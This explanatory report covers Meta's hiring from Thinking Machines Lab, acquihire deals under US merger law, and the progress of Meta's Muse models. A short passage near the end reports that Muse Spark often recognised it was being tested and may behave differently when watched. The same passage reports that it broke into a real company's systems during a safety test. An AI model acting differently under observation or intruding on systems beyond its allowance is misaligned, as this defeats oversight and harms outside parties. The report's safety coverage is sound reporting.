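Zeki's growth figures can be used to correct roughly for fast hiring. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022. At that rate, for every 100 people at the start of a year, it would gain 152 more than it lost. With 22 arrivals per departure, it would lose about 7. The same calculation for OpenAI, which grew by 97% a year, gives about 21 departures. These estimates are approximate because the growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios are for 2025 alone, but they suggest that Anthropic's lead does not come only from fast hiring. Nolan gives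 no growth rate for Meta, so the same estimate is not possible there.

Neither SignalFire nor Nolan gives a separate figure for people who joined Meta Superintelligence Labs on very large pay packages. Axios reported in August 2026 that several of these recruits had left quickly, some for OpenAI.

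## How does hiring a startup's staff differ from buying the company?

A company that buys a startup pays the startup's shareholders and takes over its technology, contracts and debts. If it instead hires the startup's engineers one at a time, it pays only the engineers and gets only their work. A licence-and-hire deal falls between the two, with a large company paying to license a startup's technology and hiring its leaders without buying the company.

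As far as anyone has reported, Meta hired its recruits from Thinking Machines Lab individually. The startup kept its technology, and its investors received nothing. US merger law clearly covers the purchase of a company and normally does not cover individual hires. Whether it covers licence-and-hire deals is unsettled.

| | Buying the company | Licence-and-hire deal | Hiring individually |
|---|---|---|---|
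| People | All staff who agree to stay | The leaders and other chosen staff | Whoever accepts an offer |
| Code and models | The buyer owns them | The buyer may use them | None |
| Customer contracts | Usually included | Usually stay with the startup | Stay with the startup |
| Who gets paid | Shareholders, including staff with shares | The startup or its shareholders, and the people hired | Only the people hired |
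| What the startup keeps | Nothing independent of its new owner | Its technology, its other staff and any cash it does not pay out | Everything except the people who left |
| US merger review | Before closing, if the deal is large enough | Usually no advance notice; legal status unsettled | Normally none |
| Example | Cognition and Windsurf, 2025 | Google and Windsurf, 2025 | Meta and Joshua Gross, 2026 |

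Even a company's buyer cannot force its staff to stay. If Murati had sold her company to Meta in 2025, Meta would have owned the code, but engineers who did not want to build products for Facebook and Instagram could still have resigned.

### Two deals for Windsurf

Within four days in July 2025, Windsurf, a startup that makes an AI coding tool, had staff hired away and was itself bought. OpenAI had earlier reportedly agreed to buy it for $3 billion. According to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*, that purchase fell through partly because Microsoft would have gained access to Windsurf's technology through its existing relationship with OpenAI.

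On 11 July, Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hired the company's chief executive, a co-founder and some of its researchers. The licence was non-exclusive, so Windsurf could still use the technology and license it to others.

For Windsurf's investors, Google's deal to hire the startup's staff was nearly as good as a sale. *More details emerge on how Windsurf's VCs and founders got paid* (Temkin, 2025) reported that half of the money went to the investors and half to pay for the people Google hired. Windsurf had raised $243 million, so the investors as a group received almost five times what they had invested. They also kept their stakes, according to a Reuters report carried by Alriyadh Daily.

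Ordinary employees were worse off. The day after the announcement, Walker (2025) answered the question in his title, *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal*, with "Maybe!" The investor Vinod Khosla called Windsurf and similar cases "bad examples of founders leaving their teams behind", according to All Global News' *Windsurf VCS and Founders Google Deal Payments Revealed*.

Three days after Google's deal, Cognition, another AI coding company, bought the rest of Windsurf, including its product and intellectual property, and offered jobs to all the staff Google had not hired. Cognition said every employee benefited financially from the purchase. All Global News cites an estimated price of about $250 million. If that is right, Google paid nearly ten times as much for a licence and the people it wanted as Cognition paid for the rest of the company. Losing its leaders had presumably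 lowered Windsurf's price, but the gap still shows how much of an AI startup's value can depend on a small part of its staff.

### Where Meta's hires fit

Meta has also hired people from a startup as a group. In June 2026 it recruited Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, three founders of the AI security startup Virtue AI, along with other members of their team, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR. The companies did not disclose the terms, so it is unclear whether Virtue AI or its investors received anything.

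In March 2026, Meta hired the founders and team of Dreamer, a startup that helped people create AI agents, and Dreamer's backers were to get their money back, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Hires Former Google Execs Behind AI Startup Dreamer* (2026). The deal did not include Dreamer's technology, according to Suresh's *Meta Hires Ex-Google, Ex-Stripe Dreamer Team Sans Tech For Superintelligence Push* (2026). So investors can be compensated even when the new employer takes on only the staff.

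No one has reported a similar arrangement for Thinking Machines Lab. The Next Web's account of the hires mentions neither a licence nor a payment to the startup. Meta therefore gained no right to use Tinker's private code, and the investors who had put in $2 billion kept their shares in a company that had lost some of its best-known people.

Don Butler's fallback for investors, selling the team to a larger company, therefore works only if the buyer has to go through the startup.

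The loss is slightly offset because shares that an engineer has not yet earned normally return to the company, which increases everyone else's percentage. In the earlier example, an engineer with a 0.5% stake who left after 14 months would return about 0.35% of the company.

The main advantage of hiring people individually was that Meta did not need Murati's consent. Meta could also choose whom it wanted, but it had to persuade each person separately.

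### What US merger law covers

The US Clayton Act prohibits buying a company's shares or assets if the effect may be "substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to report large deals to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before completing them.

Congress added the reporting requirement because completed mergers are hard to undo. Its supporters compared undoing one to unscrambling an omelet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026). Companies must usually wait 30 days after reporting a deal before completing it. If either agency asks for more information, the wait usually lasts until 30 days after the companies supply it. The agency can then let the deal proceed, negotiate changes or ask a court to block it.

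Most deals are too small to report. The main threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million. According to Bracewell's *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026*, deals above that amount but no larger than $535.5 million are reportable only if one side has at least $267.8 million in assets or annual sales and the other has at least $26.8 million. Above $535.5 million, the size of the companies does not matter.

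Meta would almost certainly have had to report a purchase of Thinking Machines Lab, because the startup's valuation was far above the main reporting threshold, which was $126.4 million in 2025.

Hiring an individual is different because the new employer acquires neither shares nor assets. A company does not own its engineers, so another company that hires them is not buying anything from it. This is true even when one person's pay exceeds the threshold, as some of Meta's reported pay packages did.

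Licence-and-hire deals are harder to classify. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) explains that many escape the reporting requirement because a non-exclusive licence combined with job offers does not fit any category in the law. But whether such a combination can amount to acquiring "assets" is unsettled and depends on the details of the licence and on any evidence that the companies chose the structure to avoid review.

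That evidence matters because an anti-avoidance rule requires the agencies to disregard any "device" companies use to avoid their reporting obligation and to judge the deal by its substance. Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) cited this rule when they urged the two agencies to investigate licence-and-hire deals and to block or reverse any that broke the law. The Progressive Policy Institute also considers the rule crucial to whether companies can keep using these deals to avoid merger review.

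A deal that no one had to report can still be illegal. The agencies may challenge it after it closes, though the Congressional Research Service notes that they rarely do. They would have to show that the company acquired shares or assets, which is the main obstacle to applying the Clayton Act to ordinary hiring.

### What the agencies have done since 2025

Officials call these deals "acquihires" or "reverse acquihires". The FTC began looking into Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI and Amazon's deal with Adept in 2024, and by May 2025 the Justice Department was investigating Google's deal with Character.AI. In January 2025, the FTC (2025) published a staff report on a related subject, partnerships between the largest cloud companies and AI developers. According to Warren and colleagues, the report warned that such partnerships could lock in the dominance of large technology companies.

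The FTC began to address licence-and-hire deals more openly in January 2026, when its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said it was "beginning to examine" them to make sure they were not an attempt to avoid merger review (Bloomberg, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026). A day earlier, another commissioner, Mark Meador, said the FTC could investigate such deals even if the companies had not reported them. In March, the agency's top antitrust official said the deals appeared designed solely to avoid the reporting requirement (Koenig, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, 2026).

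That same week, the FTC and the Justice Department asked the public how to improve merger reporting. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) describes a rise in unreported deals that have "the practical effect of eliminating a market participant", some of which leave the startup "intact but not competitively viable". The agencies were considering whether to change the reporting rules to cover such deals, including some sales of non-exclusive licences.

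Writing such a rule would be difficult. Davis Polk warned in *Antitrust agencies request public comment new changes HSR form and reporting* (2026) that a broad definition could require companies to report a lot of ordinary business. Robinson's *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (2026) reports that the agencies already received 260 notifications in November 2026. NetChoice (2026), a technology industry group, insisted that the agencies use formal rulemaking and stay within the wording of the law.

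A recent court defeat also makes it harder for the FTC to write a rule on licence-and-hire deals. In February 2026, a federal judge in Texas struck down the agency's expanded merger reporting form because it had not shown that the benefits outweighed the costs. The judge noted that the FTC could not name one illegal merger in 46 years that the old form had missed and the new one would have caught. A rule on licence-and-hire deals could face the same test, though the FTC could point to specific deals that the existing rules missed.

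According to DLA Piper (2026), the FTC aimed to propose new reporting rules by the end of 2026, but any proposal would go through public comment and further steps before taking effect. No proposal is known to have appeared by early December.

In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that each new billion-dollar deal of this kind made him "a little nervous", and that the FTC had got better at learning of them before they closed. He blamed the practice partly on the previous administration's hostility to mergers and told companies, "You don't need to do this anymore." But he described the market for language models as very competitive and thought companies were more likely to acquire technology to improve their own products than to eliminate a rival.

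The most serious known case is the Justice Department's investigation into whether Nvidia structured its December 2025 deal with the chip startup Groq to avoid antitrust review, reported in Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired several executives, including its founder. Reuters puts the deal's value at $17 billion, while other reports put it at $20 billion. The department could seek fines but is unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. An Nvidia spokesperson called the deal an example of the American system "working as designed".

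### Does hiring from startups weaken competition?

The best evidence that hiring a startup's staff differs from buying the company comes from startups that lost their leaders in a single deal. Groq, for example, had been one of Nvidia's most credible independent rivals in chips for running AI models. After losing its founder and senior engineers, it was trying to raise $650 million to rebuild.

Scale AI also declined after Meta bought a 49% stake in the company and hired Alexandr Wang, and one investor compared what remained to a "gutted fish". Warren and colleagues write that Scale cut 200 employees and stopped working with 500 contractors within weeks. Google, which was its largest customer, left along with many other customers because they regarded Scale as effectively part of Meta.

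Neither case closely matches that of Thinking Machines Lab. Much of the harm to Scale came from Meta's ownership stake, which gave rival AI companies a reason to take their business elsewhere. Meta has no reported stake in Thinking Machines Lab, and hiring eight people over about six months is less disruptive than taking a startup's leaders all at once. But unlike a licence-and-hire deal, individual hiring brings the startup no licence fee that could pay for replacements.

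Meador raised a different concern, that companies may hire talent "not to utilize it productively but to preempt rivals from accessing it" (quoted in Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector*, 2026). There is little sign of that at Meta, where Gross reportedly leads engineering teams and Andrew Tulloch worked in the group that trains the company's largest models.

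The first argument for letting engineers move freely between companies is that it benefits them. Competing offers raise their pay, and they can leave an employer whose plans they dislike. If Thinking Machines Lab could veto their moves, it would have less reason to pay them well or listen to their complaints.

New companies also depend on researchers' freedom to change employers. Murati hired much of her launch team from OpenAI. If OpenAI had been able to keep its researchers from joining a rival, she might have struggled to build the company Meta later recruited from.

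The FTC makes a similar argument against non-compete clauses. Ferguson has said that restrictions on workers can keep rival businesses from forming or growing, when those rivals might lower prices and increase innovation, according to Proskauer's *FTC Focus Antitrust Spotlight on Acqui Hires Noncompetes*. Competition authorities also act against employers that agree not to recruit one another's staff. The European Commission made its first decision against a labor-market cartel in 2025 and is investigating similar suspected agreements in data-center construction, according to Goodwin. A general rule against recruiting from competitors would have much the same effect as those agreements.

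Engineers moving freely between companies spread knowledge only up to a point. They take their skills with them, but the new employer decides how much to share. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, is a closed model, so what the recruits learn at Meta may not spread much further until they leave.

The two sides disagree largely about why a big company can outbid a startup. If the big company pays more because the engineers will do more useful work there, customers may gain from the move. But Meta had $201 billion in revenue in 2025, mostly from advertising, and could afford to overpay for people a startup needs more. Pay figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

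On balance, the argument about harm is convincing when a deal removes most of a startup's leadership at once, but much weaker for a series of individual hires. Blocking individual hires would also restrict engineers who have done nothing wrong.

### Has anyone challenged Meta's hires?

Neither Thinking Machines Lab nor any regulator, investor or competitor is known to have challenged Meta's hires from the startup. The deals Warren and colleagues describe, including those with Scale AI, Windsurf and Groq, all combined hiring with a licence or an ownership stake.

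The anti-avoidance rule would probably not help a challenger. It targets companies that disguise an acquisition, and Meta reportedly wanted an ordinary acquisition until Murati refused. The FTC's lawsuit over Meta's earlier purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp gave the company a reason to be wary of acquisitions, but it evidently did not stop Zuckerberg from approaching Murati. A judge ruled for Meta in that case in November 2025, and the FTC appealed in January 2026.

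The hires do not look much like a merger in substance either. In May 2026, Thinking Machines Lab still owned Tinker and had more than 150 employees, about twenty times the number Meta had hired from it.

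## What did Meta gain from the hires?

Meta gained about eight experienced people from Thinking Machines Lab while rebuilding its AI models, and the best known left after eleven months. The models improved a great deal in the year after Andrew Tulloch arrived, but no public source links any of the improvement to him or the other recruits.

### Muse Spark

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) calls it "the first product of a ground-up overhaul of our AI efforts". The model takes images and text, uses software tools, and reasons at length before it answers.

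Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining system. To measure the improvement, it trained a series of small models with the new method and fitted a curve to show how performance rises with computing power. By Meta's own calculation, the new method needs less than a tenth of the computing power that Llama 4 Maverick's did to reach the same performance.

The table sets the recruits' arrivals beside the release.

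| Recruit | Joined Meta | Time there before Muse Spark came out |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | October 2025 | About six months |
| Christian Gibson and Noah Shpak | February 2026 | About six to nine weeks |
| Joshua Gross | March 2026 | One to five weeks |
| Mark Jen, Yinghai Lu and Tianyi Zhang | By the second half of April 2026 | Not known; possibly none |

Gross joined when Muse Spark was almost finished, too late to have had much influence on its training, though he may have helped Meta run it for users. Of the group, only Tulloch was there for most of the nine-month rebuild, which Meta had started about three months before he joined.

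Meta's Muse Spark model impressed outside testers. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines several tests into a single score, the Intelligence Index. The firm's *Muse Spark* (2026) reports a score of 52 for the model, behind only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The two Llama 4 models had scored 18 and 13 on their release a year earlier. Part of the increase is because Muse Spark reasons before answering, which the Llama 4 models did not do and which usually raises scores on such tests.

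Muse Spark also generated only 58 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6. According to Fortune (2026), it scored 42.8% on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult medical questions, beating all its rivals.

Muse Spark's weak point was agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a long task by itself. On a test of realistic office tasks, Muse Spark scored 1,427, compared with 1,676 for GPT-5.4. Meta acknowledged gaps in coding and in long agentic tasks.

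### Where Meta's models stand in late 2026

Meta updated Muse Spark three times over the summer. In July it claimed that version 1.1 beat Google's latest Gemini at coding and reasoning (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). On 12 October it released two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls them "our most capable models" and emphasizes remembering what matters to a user and persisting with difficult tasks.

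Artificial Analysis revised its index several times during the year, so a 52 in April and a 62 in September are on different scales. The gap between Meta's model and the best model at the time is a better guide. The scores below come from the firm's 2026 reviews *Muse Spark 1.1*, *Muse Spark 1.2* and *Muse Spark 1.3*. The Muse Wonder Full score comes from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026). The last row combines data from Artificial Analysis (2026), which launched version 5 of the index, and Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

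| Meta model | When compared | Score | Best model then | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (first version) | July | 43 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 17 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | 54 | Claude Opus 5, 61 | 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, highest setting | September | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 | 4 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Mid-October | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 2 |
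| Muse Wonder | Late October, version 5 | 44 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 14 |

Until mid-October, Meta seemed to have nearly caught up. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis replaced several of its tests, and the gap widened again.

The last two rows are for different models, which explains some of the change. Muse Wonder Full is the stronger of the two, and Meta offers it only to subscribers of its coding tool, Muse Code. But Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the new index, and the next model, from Google, scored 50. So if Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder Full an overall score, it was no higher than 50, at least eight points behind the leader.

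The Chinese lab Moonshot lost ground in the same way, with its Kimi K3.1 Pro going from 3 points behind the leader to 12. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the new version of the index. Developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen, so the old version may have made the labs just behind the leaders look better than they were. The subjects also changed, with more weight on scientific research, so Meta's drop does not prove that it had been training for the tests.

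Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place a day later, Artificial Analysis reported. Meta therefore entered November behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on overall capability. Muse Wonder was also two points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Muse Spark 1.3 had been close to the top in September. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* puts it at 37 on the current index, below the median of 44 for comparable models.

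Meta does lead on some tests. Muse Wonder Full had the best result, 33%, on GDP.pdf, one of the index's tests of knowledge work. Meta's cheapest models compete better than its largest ones. Meta released Muse Ember on 9 November for "the work agents repeat all day" (*Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model*, 2026). It scores 36, matching Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.14 per task instead of $0.41. But its knowledge is poor. On a factual test, it declined to answer 64% of the questions and got only 21% right.

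At the top of the range, however, Muse Wonder costs $6.95 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs $1.27 and scores 11 points higher.

Tinker's builders had specialized in running models cheaply, so low prices would be interesting if they reflected better engineering. Muse Ember's advantage comes partly from efficiency, since it generates about a third as many tokens as Claude Haiku 5.5. It also comes partly from pricing, because Meta charges 60% less for text that the model has already processed, which makes up most of the cost in agentic tests. Meta can afford to sell below cost, and Alexandr Wang described the price of Muse Spark 1.3 as "aggressive" in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

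Most of these models are closed, although Albergotti described the Muse family as open source. One exception is Muse Glimmer, which Meta presents as an open-weight model for agents that run on a user's own device.

### The Muse agent

On 8 September Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that uses apps and websites on its user's behalf. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promotes it as the first such agent "built for everyone". People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. It can book travel, fill in forms and bargain over a bill, and it can keep working on longer projects after they close the app. It launched first in the United States and is free for most uses.

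Each user's agent runs on a separate virtual computer in Meta's cloud. A second program, the Sentinel, runs on the same machine and must approve anything the agent sends to the internet. The agent asks the user before it sends an email or buys something, and it can use passwords without seeing them. These are Meta's descriptions of its safeguards.

Programmers were already using agents such as OpenClaw, so "first" is an overstatement. Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) more cautiously calls it one of the first times a major technology company has introduced an agent for the mass market. The product had been in development for a long time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), and Zuckerberg had presented it as an important next step. Meta has not published how many people use it, and the tests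 above measure only the models behind the agent, not the agent itself.

### Does anyone credit the recruits?

No known article or company post credits any of the recruits with a specific piece of this work. Meta attributes Muse Wonder to "the work of teams across Meta". Tulloch said on his website only that he was "working on superintelligence" in TBD Lab.

Albergotti reported that Tulloch put off leaving until the Muse launch. This is the strongest hint that Meta gained from the hires, since the delay would make sense if he had an important part in the launch, but he could also have been waiting for a bonus or for shares to vest.

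If Tinker's builders made a difference, it would most likely show in the summer updates. Tinker's customers use reinforcement learning to train models to do tasks, and Muse Spark improved most on agentic tasks. Between July and August, its score on the office-work test rose by 260 points. Between August and September, its success rate on a test of banking tasks rose from 35% to 47%, and to 52% at the highest setting, the best result of any model at the time. Gross had been at Meta for at least four months when version 1.2 came out, long enough to have contributed.

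But Meta had named agentic work and coding as its weaknesses in April and would have worked on them with or without him. Meta's explanation for Muse Wonder's improvement also suggests that Tinker was not the cause. Meta compared the new model with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks it had targeted in the later stages of training and on tasks it had not. At the same score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better than Muse Spark 1.3 on the others. Meta attributes this to "larger, stronger base models", meaning more and better pretraining, which Tinker does not do.

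Other labs also caught up during the same months. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Meta and Z.ai had all come within ten points of the leader since early June. None of the founding members whom Business Insider counted as leaving Thinking Machines Lab went to Moonshot or Z.ai. These two Chinese labs therefore closed much of the gap without them, and Meta might have done so too.

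The startup's former staff were also a small part of Meta's hiring. In the same month as the reports about Gross and the others, three leaders of Stargate, OpenAI's data-center project, were planning to join Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026). Because so many people joined at once, a better model from Meta is weak evidence for the value of any one group.

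### Where the recruits are now

Albergotti broke the news of Tulloch's departure on 9 September, the day after the Muse launch, citing one person briefed on the matter. The next day, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was joining Anthropic, citing people familiar with the situation, so more than one anonymous source supports the destination. The Next Web found that Tulloch's website still listed him at Meta that day, and that neither company had confirmed the move. As of early December, no confirmation from Meta, Anthropic or Tulloch is known, nor is his reason for leaving.

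If he did go to Anthropic, Meta lost his future work, and he would now be using his experience from TBD Lab at the company whose models Meta was trying to match.

Luke Metz, by contrast, joined Meta in late August after seven months back at OpenAI, reporting to Wang, according to Fried. Meta was his third leading lab in eight months. Meta has not said what he is working on, and his pay is unknown, The Next Web reported. Given his short stay at OpenAI, his move may not be a lasting gain for Meta.

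| Recruit | Latest known employer | Latest report |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Anthropic, reportedly | September 2026 |
| Luke Metz | Meta | August 2026 |
| Joshua Gross | Meta | April 2026 |
| Mark Jen, Yinghai Lu and Tianyi Zhang | Meta | April 2026 |
| Christian Gibson and Noah Shpak | Meta | Unattributed reports of a February 2026 move |

There are no known reports of the last six making a later move. They may all still be at Meta, in which case Gross has been there for about nine months. The lack of news is only moderate evidence that they are, because the press took weeks to notice Gross's arrival and could take as long to notice a quiet departure. But hobbyists now watch AI researchers' online profiles closely, and one of them spotted Metz's move before any newsroom did.

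### Spending, layoffs and other strains

Meta plans capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026, equal to 57% to 67% of its 2025 revenue. This includes a $27 billion joint venture with the cloud company Nebius for a very large data center. Meta trained the Muse Wonder models at another very large data center, Prometheus, whose capacity it describes as "gigawatt-scale".

Meta has paid for some of this by cutting jobs in other parts of the company. In January it cut more than 1,000 jobs at Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, The Information's Palazzolo reported. In April The Next Web reported that another 8,000 layoffs would begin on 20 May, in Reality Labs, recruiting, sales and global operations, and that Meta had explicitly presented them as a way to move money into AI. The recruits' pay can account for only a small part of that money, because data centers cost far more.

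Some of Meta's existing researchers left as the new ones arrived. Yann LeCun told the Financial Times in January that many people had already gone and "a lot of people who haven't yet left will leave". He was not a neutral source, since he had just lost an argument over reporting to Wang, whom he called "young and inexperienced". But LeCun then raised $1 billion for a new company, AMI Labs, and drew its founding team almost entirely from Meta's AI research organization. Axios reported in August that several highly paid recruits had also quickly left, which suggests that he was at least partly right. No one has published a full count of departures from Meta Superintelligence Labs.

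The stronger models have had safety problems. Before the first release, the safety group Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognized it was being tested more often than any other model the group had examined. Such a model may behave differently once people are using it. Meta found early signs of this in a few tests and concluded that they were no reason to delay the release. In August, Muse Spark broke into a real company's systems during a safety test, according to The Next Web. Axios reports that a contractor had given the model internet access. Wang told Axios that Meta had increased its spending on safety but had "not yet had to pause".

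Meta also still pays Microsoft hundreds of millions of dollars a year to rent AI models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to The Next Web. This suggests that Meta's own models did not yet meet all its needs, though a company can have other good reasons to use several suppliers.

### Did the hiring pay off?

The best argument that Meta gained from the hires is based on how much it spends on computers. If Meta pays each of the eight people it hired from the startup $500 million over four years, the top of the range reported for most of its offers there in 2025, the total is $1 billion a year. That is less than 1% of Meta's capital spending this year, so making its computers even 1% more useful would roughly cover the group's pay. Improvements in training can be far larger. Meta, for example, claims a tenfold saving over Llama 4.

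This calculation favors Meta, because much of the equipment serves advertising and social media, which the recruits may never work on, and it will last for several years. Still, given these numbers, paying a few engineers so much is not necessarily reckless.

Meta's defenders can also point out that a year after Llama 4 failed, the company had a model close to the leading ones. It then produced an update almost every month and a consumer agent by September.

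The timing is the skeptics' best argument. Meta began the rebuild before any of these people arrived and had nearly finished its first model before Gross joined. Reputedly its most expensive recruit from the startup left within a year, apparently for a stronger competitor. After more than a year of hiring, Meta was still behind the same three American companies whose models had beaten Muse Spark in April.

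Meta's gain depends mostly on whom it would have hired otherwise. Many engineers at OpenAI, Google and xAI can split a model across thousands of GPUs, and Meta was recruiting from those companies too. If those engineers would have done the job about as well, Meta gained little from hiring Murati's staff in particular, even if each of them was worth the money. Tulloch is the most likely exception, because he already knew Meta's systems and arrived early enough to influence Muse Spark. The public evidence doesn't show whether Gross and the others made minor or important contributions.

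## What happened to Thinking Machines Lab afterwards?

Thinking Machines Lab kept growing while people left. By May 2026 it had five times as many staff as at its launch, and between July and November it released four models of its own. That autumn it was seeking about $5 billion at a valuation of roughly $40 billion, more than three times its 2025 valuation but less than the $50 billion it had discussed with investors a year earlier. As of early December, there were no reports that the round had closed.

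### Recruits from Meta

Engineers also moved from Meta to Thinking Machines Lab. In late April 2026, TechCrunch reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of the startup's recent hires for its article *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain* and found that more of the startup's researchers came from Meta than from any other employer.

The best known is Soumith Chintala, the chief technology officer, who had spent 11 years at Meta. Piotr Dollár co-wrote the paper on Segment Anything, a Meta model that picks out the objects in a picture, according to daily.dev's summary of the article. Weiyao Wang joined in April after eight years at Meta, where he worked on systems that interpret images alongside other kinds of data. Kenneth Li, who has a doctorate from Harvard, joined the same month after ten months at Meta, TechCrunch reported.

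Thinking Machines also recruited from other companies. *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain* names Erik Wijmans, from Apple, and Neal Wu, a founding member of Cognition, which bought what was left of Windsurf. Liliang Ren joined in March from Microsoft, where he had spent two and a half years training models for code.

The LinkedIn finding does not establish that Thinking Machines Lab hired as many people from Meta as it lost to Meta. TechCrunch wrote only that the pattern "appears" in the profiles, and it gave no count. Profiles can also be out of date or missing, which could also affect Business Insider's count of thirteen departures, since that came from LinkedIn too. Meta is one of the largest employers of AI researchers, so a startup that hired at random from the big companies would end up with many people from Meta.

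The headcount figures are rough but consistent. The company had 29 people in February 2025 and about 50 that August. *Meta has now poached five founding members from Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines* (Drecksler, 2026) put the number at roughly 130 in mid-April 2026. TechCrunch reported 140 about a week later, and Business Insider reported more than 150 in May.

The company had to hire at least 113 people in nine months, or about a dozen a month, to grow from 50 to 150 while losing thirteen founding members. At that rate, it replaced the thirteen in about five weeks. But headcount doesn't measure the knowledge lost, because new recruits don't know why the first team built the training system the way it did.

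### Computing power from Nvidia and Google

In March 2026, the startup partnered with Nvidia, already an investor. In April it signed a cloud deal with Google that gives it access to Nvidia's GB300 chips. The deal is worth several billion dollars, according to daily.dev's summary, and Google announced it at its annual cloud conference.

TechCrunch wrote that the Google deal put the startup "in the same infrastructure tier as Anthropic and Meta". That may be fair if it refers to the generation of chips the startup can use, but not if it refers to quantity, because Meta spends far more on equipment.

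The Google deal is still very large for a company that raised $2 billion in its seed round. Thinking Machines Lab is presumably paying over several years and will probably need money from new investors to do so.

If a shortage of GPUs helped persuade people to leave, these agreements came too late to keep most of them. Tulloch left five months before the Nvidia partnership, and the group that went to OpenAI left two months before it. After the agreements, people who had stayed or were considering an offer from the startup had less reason to choose a bigger company for its GPUs.

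### Inkling

On 15 July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, the first model it had trained from scratch. The company built it in under nine months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026). The work therefore began no earlier than mid-October 2025, just after Tulloch told his colleagues he was leaving, and continued through all the departures of the following winter and spring.

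Inkling accepts text, images and audio and produces text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* reports that the model has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them, about 4%, for each token. This is possible because Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model, with most of its parameters in small networks called experts. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 256 of them. When a token reaches the layer, a router scores the experts and sends the token to the six with the highest scores. Two more experts process every token. The layer then combines the eight results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

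The total number of parameters determines how much memory a model needs, and the number of active parameters largely determines how much arithmetic it does. Inkling therefore does little arithmetic for its size, but it needs about 2 terabytes of memory, or 600 gigabytes in a compressed version, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. The full version would fill 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Anyone may download Inkling, but few organizations have the equipment to fine-tune it, which gives the rest a reason to pay for Tinker.

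Inkling drew on work by two Chinese labs, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Its mixture-of-experts design "largely follows" that of DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had published. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines Lab also used text written by Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model.

Thinking Machines Lab used the Kimi text after pretraining Inkling. A newly pretrained model can continue a text but follows instructions poorly, so developers first train it on examples of good answers. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka notes that the company took these examples from Kimi K2.5 and other open-weight models. It then switched to reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Borrowing the first examples saves a lot of work, but the company has said that its next generation of models won't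 use borrowed examples.

A model trained on a Chinese model's answers can also learn to avoid political subjects. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling to answer directly on topics that governments may censor, and reports that it did well on a censorship test by Cognition.

The table compares Inkling with two closed models and two open-weight rivals, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and GLM 5.2 from the Chinese lab Z.ai. All figures are percentages, and higher is better. Thinking Machines Lab compiled them from its own tests, its rivals' announcements and, for the academic questions, results from Artificial Analysis.

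| Test | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra | GLM 5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions, text only) | 29.7 | 26.6 | 40.1 | 53.3 | 47.2 |
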